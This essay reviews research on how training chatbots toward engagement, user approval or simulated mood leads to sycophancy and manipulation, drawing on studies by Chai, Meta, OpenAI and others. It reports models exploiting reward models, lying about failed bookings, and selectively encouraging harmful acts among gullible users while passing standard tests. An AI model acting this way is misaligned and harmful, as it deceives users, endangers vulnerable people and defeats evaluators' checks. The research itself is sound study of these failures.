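The models on Chai learned to hold people's attention because their developers rewarded replies that kept a conversation going. Training of this kind needs a number for each reply or conversation, but developers can't directly measure whether a reply was good for someone. So they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about, and their choice of proxy affects how a model learns to treat people's feelings.

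### Approval, engagement, simulated emotion and wellbeing

*Approval* is a user's own verdict on a reply, such as a thumbs-up. It shows whether the user liked the reply at the time, but not whether the advice was sound. Few people give it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand.

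Every user produces *engagement* data just by using the product, and returning for a month takes more commitment than tapping a heart. But a count of visits doesn't show why people return. The woman whose father died might write to a chatbot every night because it helps her or because she can't stop, and the company's records would look the same in both cases.

*Simulated emotion* is a mood score from a language model playing a user. Developers can run thousands of these conversations cheaply, track the mood from reply to reply, and test bad replies without hurting anyone. The score is one model's prediction of how a person would react, which may differ from how people do react.

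*Measured wellbeing* is how people are doing in their lives, which researchers might assess with questionnaires about loneliness before and after several weeks of use. It comes closest to what matters for the user, but it is slow and expensive to collect, relies on self-reports, and is very hard to trace to any particular reply.

These measures often agree. Han and colleagues found that when the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But the measures can conflict, for example when a user says goodbye. If the bereaved woman says she is going to ring her brother, a friend would wish her good night, and whether a chatbot learns to do the same depends on which measure it is trained to improve.

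### Chai's rule for an engaging reply

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company made these chatbots more engaging. The work used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that is very weak by present standards, but few companion companies have described their methods so openly.

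The main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. The company also tracked retention, the share of new users who come back on a given day, usually the thirtieth, after their first conversation. Since retention takes a month to measure, Irvine and colleagues needed a quicker label they could attach to every reply. They counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, where the developers choose K.

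Suppose the bereaved woman has a five-turn conversation with an AI assistant, each turn with one message from her and one reply. In the fourth reply, the assistant suggests that she call her brother. She says she will do it now, and in the fifth reply the assistant wishes her good night.

| Reply | Messages from her afterwards | Label if K = 1 | Label if K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | engaging | engaging |
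| 2 | 3 | engaging | engaging |
| 3 | 2 | engaging | engaging |
| 4 (ring your brother) | 1 | engaging | not engaging |
| 5 (good night) | 0 | not engaging | not engaging |

A graceful goodbye that ends the conversation always gets the low label, because no message follows it and K is at least one. An insult that made her close the app would get the same label. With K = 2, so does the suggestion to ring her brother, which may have been the most useful reply of the evening. These are inferences from the rule, and Irvine and colleagues did not test how their system handled goodbyes. (Other researchers have found companion apps that press users to stay when they try to leave, but that doesn't show that a rule like this one is the cause.)

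The company had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot and labelled with what the user did next. Irvine and colleagues used up to 24 million of them to train a reward model, a small version of GPT-2. A later version of the reward model took roughly the last 200 words of a conversation and estimated the probability that the final reply would receive the high label.

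They then used the reward model to choose replies, without changing the chatbot itself. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. If the woman wrote that she ought to go to bed, and three of four candidate replies asked her a question while the fourth said good night, a question would probably score highest, since people answer questions more often than farewells. Going from four candidates to 16 made conversations about 14% longer but quadrupled the computation needed to write replies. Conversations also became 3% shorter for each second that users had to wait, and the company settled on four candidates.

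Irvine and colleagues evaluated the method with A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. The reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised 30-day retention by just over 30%. The retention figure is relative, so if 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active after 30 days, a 30% increase means that 130 were.

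These two gains did not come from the same label. Users of the app can press a button to replace a reply they dislike, so Irvine and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether the user would leave a reply alone, and another to predict both events together:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
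| The user does not replace the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that do most to prolong a conversation are not the ones that do most to bring users back the next month, so a developer who looked only at conversation length would have picked the label that was worst for retention. Neither column measures whether the users were better off. Irvine and colleagues regard engagement and entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot. That view is reasonable for people who open the app for fun, but less so for those who open it because they are lonely.

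Microsoft's XiaoIce, a social chatbot launched in China in 2014, had a similar target years before Chai. Li Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2020 how they tuned it for the expected number of conversation turns per session, and reported an average of 23. They wanted to raise this average over the long run, so they accepted skills that shortened conversations at first by completing tasks quickly, because they expected these skills to strengthen the user's bond with the system. Chai's label depends only on the next one or two messages. A long-run average can reward a well-timed goodbye, but only if it leads to longer conversations later.

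### Engagement as a target at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger effort to raise engagement. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. In week-long A/B tests, the best versions raised the average share of days on which people used the characters by 8.8%, and raised the amount of use among those who used them at all by 19.4%.

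The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, which is almost Chai's rule with K = 1. They used its scores to help select examples for fine-tuning but chose not to reward the chatbot directly for high scores, because it could too easily learn to raise them without getting better. Predictions of thumbs-up had the same problem. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on these signals may learn to flatter.

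Even the annotators' preferences could mislead. When Meta tested version 12, the reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But usage fell by 2.9%, because the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Nie and colleagues have since treated any figure above 65% as a warning.

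They could detect this failure because they measured engagement, their actual goal, separately from the reward model's estimate of it. A company that used engagement as a proxy for its users' wellbeing would need to measure wellbeing separately to notice the equivalent failure. Otherwise, a version that kept people talking but made them lonelier would look like a success.

### Approval and the GPT-4o update

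Chai also tried approval as a target by asking users to rate some replies from one to four stars. Since 84% of the ratings were four stars, they contained little information about what set the best replies apart. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error.

Hearts on Meta's assistant were more informative. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them from real users, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to end conversations for no reason, and in some it said goodbye after every message. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

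People often give a heart as they leave. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye, even to people who had only just arrived. Chai's rule instead gives the low label to every goodbye that ends a conversation. Neither signal measures whether it is a good time to stop.

The best-known failure of this kind involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users where the facts or their interests called for something else. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it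 began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores each reply with several weighted reward signals during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

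A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the bereaved woman asks whether to send her brother a furious message about the house. The primary signal gives 8 points to a reply that advises her to wait and 5 to one that calls her anger justified and tells her to send it. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the first reply 4 points and the second 9. If the primary signal has 65% of the weight, the cautious reply scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4. At 60%, the scores reverse, and training starts to push the model toward telling her to send the message. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how several changes that each look harmless can add up to a model that behaves very differently.

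Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

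The A/B test was much weaker evidence than it seemed. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it mostly measured whether people liked the model, which had just been trained to be liked. The testers' doubts were vague and came from few people, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

It is less certain that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it published no experiment that separates their effects. Still, the explanation fits what both teams at Meta found when they used approval from real users. OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, to test for sycophancy before release,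 and to consider an early trial phase with volunteers. Such problems can also arise without user feedback, when developers fine-tune a model on friendly examples to make it warmer.

### When a few users reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a far more extreme version of this failure with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model. The model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as those users would. The researchers then trained the first model to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

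They did this in four kinds of situation, or environments:

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, and the user cannot see the error | To say that it succeeded, or to put the user off the trip |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
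| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model started out behaving well in nearly all of these situations and could discover bad replies only by happening to write one. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

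At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is plausible for the failed bookings, since nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would object to a chatbot that recommended heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now gave sensible ratings and had background notes implying that they made their own decisions. The rest rewarded encouragement and had notes implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

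Such a small group can matter because the model doesn't have to treat everyone alike. Among 1,000 users, 20 would reward encouragement and 980 would punish it. A model that encouraged nobody would please 980 of them, but one that can tell the groups apart from what it reads can please all 1,000, so training keeps pushing the model toward treating them differently. The notes did not have to mention gullibility, because other differences between the groups also worked as cues.

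This makes the harm hard to find. A tester who posed as 100 typical users would expect to see the bad behaviour about twice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. When the researchers had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's good.

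Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy environment this barely reduced the harm, even when such examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking environment the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, which the reviewer was less likely to recognise as harmful.

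The experiments do not show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues designed some users to reward harm, and they concede that the feedback in the action-advice environment was unrealistic. They showed that if some users reward harmful replies, and the text contains signs of who those users are, then training on their feedback can teach a model to identify them. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the model significantly more harmful than training on one or two steps did, so the experiments provide little evidence about manipulation that unfolds slowly.

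Later work with real users supports the general mechanism but not yet the worst results. The needless goodbyes on Meta's assistant and the sycophancy of GPT-4o both appeared after training on feedback from real people, and were fairly mild and easy to notice. Nobody at either company reported that a model had singled out vulnerable users, but this is only weak reassurance because averages over millions of people would not reveal it.

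### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show what could go wrong, but other researchers use them to make chatbots more empathetic. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) is the clearest example. It turns SAGE, the benchmark in which a language model plays a person with a problem, into a training method.

DeepSeek-V3 plays the user. It receives a personality, a detailed story about something that has gone wrong, and a hidden wish, such as wanting someone to listen. After each reply from the chatbot, it writes out what the reply was meant to do, whether that fits the wish, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then moves the character's mood up or down by at most ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers to match the new mood.

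The conversation stops when the mood reaches 0 or 100, or after a set number of turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final mood divided by 100, so a character who ends at 80 gives a reward of 0.8. A character whose mood reaches 100 thanks the chatbot and says goodbye. The highest reward therefore comes from a happy goodbye, and in this respect the target is better than Chai's.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios. Its average score on 100 new ones rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models available. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's results in mathematics hardly changed. The model did best when it had to write out its thoughts before each reply. It learned less from a stricter, more reserved simulated user, probably because a model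 that is nearly always wrong early in training gets little useful feedback.

The researchers call these rewards "verifiable", a word that usually describes rewards in mathematics and programming. The comparison is misleading because the language model, unlike a proof checker, only estimates how an imaginary person would feel. The model follows fixed steps and outputs its reasoning, which makes the score easier to inspect but not necessarily correct.

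What the simulated users want matters just as much. In 66 of the 500 scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree, and in another 57 the user wants sincere praise for what they did. Together these make up about a quarter of the scenarios. In 66 others the user wants help reflecting on their own conduct, and in 66 more they want a critical analysis of what happened, so the method can also reward frankness, but only with users who want it. If a user wants to hear that she is blameless and she isn't, telling her the truth will lower her mood and the reward. As training went on, praise and deeper expressions of empathy became much more common, while advice remained rare.

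DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the final test, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that model rates highly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han et al., 2026) retested the method with three newer models as judges. On the same benchmark, the trained model scored between 46.5 and 65.0, depending on the judge. This was still far above the untrained model, though other settings may also have differed. On EQ-Bench 3, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the trained and untrained models scored about the same with all three judges. The training therefore improved scores from other judges in simulated conversations, but the improvement did not carry over well to a different kind of test.

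A single score at the end of a conversation can't identify which replies helped, so Zhu and colleagues, who built EIBench, also reward each reply that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to talk. *MICA* (2026) explains why the reward should depend on the change in a user's mood rather than its level. If a clumsy reply lowers a cheerful user's mood from 85 to 80, and a good one raises a miserable user's mood from 20 to 30, a reward based on the level would favour the clumsy reply. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such methods typically track only one aspect of the user's state, and proposes balancing how users feel against how they understand their situation as their needs change.

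Huang and colleagues change the scoring criteria during the conversation. Before each reply, a model trained on human preferences writes criteria for that moment and sets the weight given to understanding the user, comforting them, or helping them to act. Comfort usually gets the most weight early in a conversation, and understanding does after about eight turns. When this reward replaced the original one, the Tencent method scored between 91.4 and 98.9 on its own benchmark and also improved on EQ-Bench 3. Fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology compared replies without knowing which model had written them. They chose the new method's reply 51.5% of the time, the original method's 24.6%, and MICA's 23.9%.

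This is good evidence that the new method produces better replies, but the annotators judged single replies in other people's conversations. The human check on simulated emotion therefore also measured approval, this time from bystanders. Huang and colleagues warn that a reward that adapts to the user can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and that anyone who deploys such a model should watch for manipulation and over-reliance.

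### Using wellbeing to choose between models

None of these developers trained a model on measured wellbeing, probably because such measurements provide too little information about individual replies. If each of the 981 people in the 28-day trial with OpenAI received ten replies a day, each person's 280 replies would share a single before-and-after difference in loneliness. The trial would yield only 981 such differences, while Chai had 50 million labelled examples. Loneliness also changes for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, such as a new job or a funeral. Han and colleagues note that even retention, which is much easier to record, can be difficult to model because it depends so little on any one reply.

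Wellbeing could still be useful at a later stage, for choosing between trained models. Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on quick labels, gave each to a separate group of users, and waited 30 days to see which group was most likely to come back. The model with the highest return rate was not the one with the longest conversations. A company could run the same experiment but measure loneliness or dependence instead, and release the version whose users were doing best after a month. It would need large groups, because the differences would probably be small. It would also have to follow up the people who stopped using the product, since some of them may have left because they no longer needed it.

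## Warmth, flattery and factual accuracy

GPT-4o began to flatter users after OpenAI changed how it rewarded the model. A model can also start agreeing with users' mistakes after developers train it only to sound friendlier. Researchers disagree about whether the friendliness causes these problems, partly because "warm", "validating" and "sycophantic" describe different traits that often appear in the same reply.

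### Four responses to one message

Suppose the woman whose father died writes a few weeks later, "I feel awful. I shouted at my brother at the funeral because he never got Dad antibiotics, and they would have cured his flu." A chatbot's reply could contain any or all of the following:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Warmth | "I'm really glad you told me." |
| Validation of a feeling | "It makes sense that you're angry and miserable." |
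| Validation of an action | "You were right to shout at him." |
| Agreement with a false belief | "Yes, antibiotics would have cured the flu." |

A reply is warm if its language leads her to see the chatbot as friendly and well-meaning. Validating her feeling only acknowledges that she has it and that it is understandable. Whether she was right to shout is a moral judgement, and sensible people might disagree about it. The claim that antibiotics treat flu is false, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics work against bacteria.

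A chatbot could kindly tell her that antibiotics would not have cured the flu and that her brother may be blaming himself too. It could also take her side without any warmth. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and who asked a model whether he was in the wrong. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply is as impersonal as a case report, but it endorses the deception.

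*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for separating sycophancy from ordinary kindness. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has revealed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply moves towards it, and this makes the reply less truthful, critical or complete. Telling the woman that her anger makes sense is empathy, because it affirms her feelings without misleading her. If the chatbot only consoled her and did not correct her mistake about the antibiotics, the reply could be sycophantic even if it contained no false statements.

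The rule works well for facts but is harder to apply to the shouting, because "you were right" misleads her only if she was wrong. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 examples. Validating feelings may also sometimes be harmful. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper about delusions that develop in conversations with AI, suggests that feeling understood can itself make people defer to a chatbot, whatever the chatbot is validating.

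### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on warmer replies and checked whether they made more mistakes. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, to GPT-4o. The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in them. The instructions, reproduced in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for caring language, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, with every fact left unchanged. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts had not changed.

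Each model answered the same questions before and after this training. There were 500 questions each from tests of trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, and 125 prompts that invited the model to spread disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Afterwards, error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. Adjusted for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points.

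The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, much larger than the average of 7.43 across all five models and all four tests on questions without added remarks. On those questions, the average increase was below 10 points for every test, so the range presumably describes the worse combinations of model, test and added remarks. It indicates how large the effect can get but is a poor estimate of its typical size.

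The added remarks were sentences about the user's mood, relationship with the model, or stakes in the answer. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user deferred to the model. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user proposed a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. These results suggest that a warm model would be especially unreliable for someone who is both upset and mistaken, like the woman who believes in the antibiotics.

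A company relying on standard tests would have missed most of this increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the training changed how the models balanced accuracy against other aims in open conversation, and removed little knowledge. Avoiding disagreement with the user can't fully explain the errors, because they also rose on trivia questions where the user had expressed no opinion. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduces the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points.

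In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. This suggests that the warm tone did the damage, rather than fine-tuning on these conversations in itself.

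### Separating warmth from retraining

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment needed a different control. Fine-tuning on any new material can make a model worse at other tasks, so they also trained models on ChatGPT's replies without changing the tone.

They took 15,870 conversations from the same public source and made three versions. One kept the original replies, and one made every reply warm. In the third, "adaptive" version, the tone depended on the subject: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and law, and warm only for personal matters. They then trained three open models of about eight billion parameters on each version. These are the average scores of the three models, in per cent:

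| Test | Before training | Original tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Medical exam | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 | 46 | 55 | 70 |

The honesty test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure from a prompt, such as an instruction to write an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax. On the other three tests, average scores fell after every kind of training, and the warm models did about as well on average as those trained on the original replies. Retraining itself therefore explains the losses on factual questions in this experiment, with no additional loss from warmth.

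The cold control partly addresses this objection. It used the same conversations as the warm training and, for the two open models, the same settings, yet the cold models mostly kept or improved their accuracy. The comparison is less even for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version more gently than its warm one. But a cold style may also affect accuracy. Suppose that retraining adds five points of error, a cold model's concise style removes five, and a warm style adds three. The cold model would look undamaged, and all eight of the warm model's extra points would seem to come from warmth, when only three did. The control is therefore good evidence that style matters, but we can't use it to determine how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth.

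Both teams may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues did not run the cold control on their two smallest models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, which may be easier to damage, and used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Their medical and misconception tests were also multiple-choice. Ibrahim's warm models mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice exam too, so this format could miss errors that appear when a model answers in its own words.

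Some of Shi, Mehreen and colleagues' own results count against warmth. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. The warm models' scores on trivia, misconceptions and the medical exam then changed by no more than three points, although one of them lost six points on a separate test of medical reasoning. But the warm models lost honesty in all three cases:

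| Model | Honesty before training | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

This experiment had no version retrained with an unchanged tone, so retraining itself may explain part of the fall. Still, the warm models were less honest than the adaptive ones every time. The adaptive training included firm corrections of users' mistakes, so it probably taught the models something about when to disagree as well as how to sound. But the adaptive models were still sycophantic. On a separate test where users stated their opinions, even the best adaptive model picked the answer that matched the user's view about 90% of the time.

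Accuracy can fall without any retraining. When the researchers only changed the models' instructions, telling them to behave like the user's closest and most supportive friend, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.0% to 42.6% on the medical exam and from 74.3% to 57.9% on the test of common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.4 and 1.1 points on the same tests. But the same instructions raised Llama's score in school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because their detail helped a weak model organise its work. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that instructions to be warm reduced accuracy, though less consistently than fine-tuning did.

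Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make one small model more empathetic. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of five, while its scores for trivia and honesty each fell by about six points. This was a single preliminary run, but it used neither the public conversations nor the warm rewrites that the two teams disagree about.

### Taking the user's side

A reply about antibiotics is easy to mark right or wrong, but there is often no agreed answer on whether to validate a user's actions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and reported that the models affirmed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did.

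The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. For 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, a difference of 48 points. Another set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had answered yes to all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51%. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

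The requests for advice provide the best evidence of bias towards the user, because people's answers to them went both ways while the models' answers leaned heavily towards approval. The Reddit posts are weaker evidence, since a model that tossed a coin would have sided with the poster half the time without favouring anyone. The approval rates for the requests, including the models' 87%, count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests.

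Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had blamed the person asking, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot, over eight turns. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed these ratings compared with the critical one:

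| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, named author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

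Yet people rated the sycophantic AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it for similar questions. A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments compare approval with criticism and have no neutral group, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn than they would have been without advice, or whether criticism made them more conciliatory. The live chats are the most realistic but also harder to judge, because some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

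One experiment presented both the approving and the critical replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. Telling the woman coolly that she was right to shout at her brother would therefore be no safer than telling her warmly. But the experiment tested only how a warm reply affects its reader. Ibrahim and colleagues studied how training for warmth affects the model, and they report early evidence that warm models also approve more often of users' actions when they shouldn't. If so, warmth could still do harm by making bad advice more common.

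Readers also changed their minds just as much when they thought the reply came from an AI as from a person, even though they trusted the AI less. The effect was stronger for people who considered the adviser objective.

In July 2026, Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, with a response from Cheng and colleagues. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison with people. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes passages in which Meng points out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life. Reducing sycophancy could also make AI seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use.

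In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline is perfect, since people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, sometimes all at once. They had compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict, and got similar results when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They left open whether AI flatters more than a friend would.

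Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people in general, but not the experiments, which don't depend on a human baseline. Comparing AI with a friend would also miss a difference in how people treat the advice. The woman knows that her best friend is on her side and can allow for that, but she may think a chatbot's approval is impartial, and so be more influenced by it.

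### Whether the trade-off is inherent

A reply can be both warm and correct, as the kind correction about the antibiotics would be, so the trade-off isn't logically necessary. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the trade-off comes from human habits. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting anyone, and a model that learns from their writing may learn to do the same when it writes warmly. This would fit the experiment in which Claude endorsed a user's delusion after researchers strengthened its "loving" vector.

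How much accuracy suffers depends on how developers ask for warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini three kinds of instructions. One asked for plain, direct answers, another put accuracy first and allowed warmth where it was appropriate, and the last put emotional connection above everything else:

| Instructions | Empathy (out of 5) | Common misconceptions | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
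| Plain | 3.67 | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy first | 3.79 | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| Emotional connection first | 4.73 | 81.1% | 74.4% |

When the instructions put accuracy first, the model did slightly better on all three measures than with plain instructions, so a little extra warmth did not reduce accuracy. The largest gain in empathy came with a small loss of accuracy. However, the model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and fairly weak, and an AI judge scored the empathy.

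More recent models can also overcorrect for sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the user should not get validation and in others where the user deserved it. Instructions to prioritise accuracy made every model less sycophantic, but also made them withhold deserved validation more often, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, instructions that expressly allowed warmth still had this side effect on two of them. Because 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, experiments with a single question and answer, like most of those on warmth, may underestimate sycophancy.

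Most of the trade-off therefore seems to come from training choices, especially making every reply warm and rewarding friendliness without checking the facts. Developers can reduce it by matching the tone to the task, though nobody in these studies eliminated both flattery and undeserved coldness. Some conflict would remain even with better training, because a user who wants approval may like an honest reply less, however gently the chatbot puts it. Ibrahim's team and Shi and Mehreen's team both propose rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together during training, but neither has yet tested whether a model trained this way can keep both.

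## Short-term comfort and lasting wellbeing

People can like a flattering reply that leaves them worse off. Similarly, a comforting conversation may make someone feel better tonight but do nothing for them over the next month, or even leave them lonelier. Researchers have followed chatbot users for periods ranging from fifteen minutes to a year. Whether their results are encouraging depends partly on what is good for a person, and philosophers disagree about that.

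### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that pleasant experiences outweigh unpleasant ones. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

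Suppose that a year after her father's death, the woman confides only in a chatbot. She has a job and gets on with her neighbours, but she no longer rings her brother. She looks forward to talking to the chatbot each evening and says, truthfully, that she is content.

Hedonists consider a person's whole life, so they would have no objection to this arrangement as long as it lasted, but they would object if it was likely to make her miserable later, for example because the company closed the service and she had nobody left to talk to.

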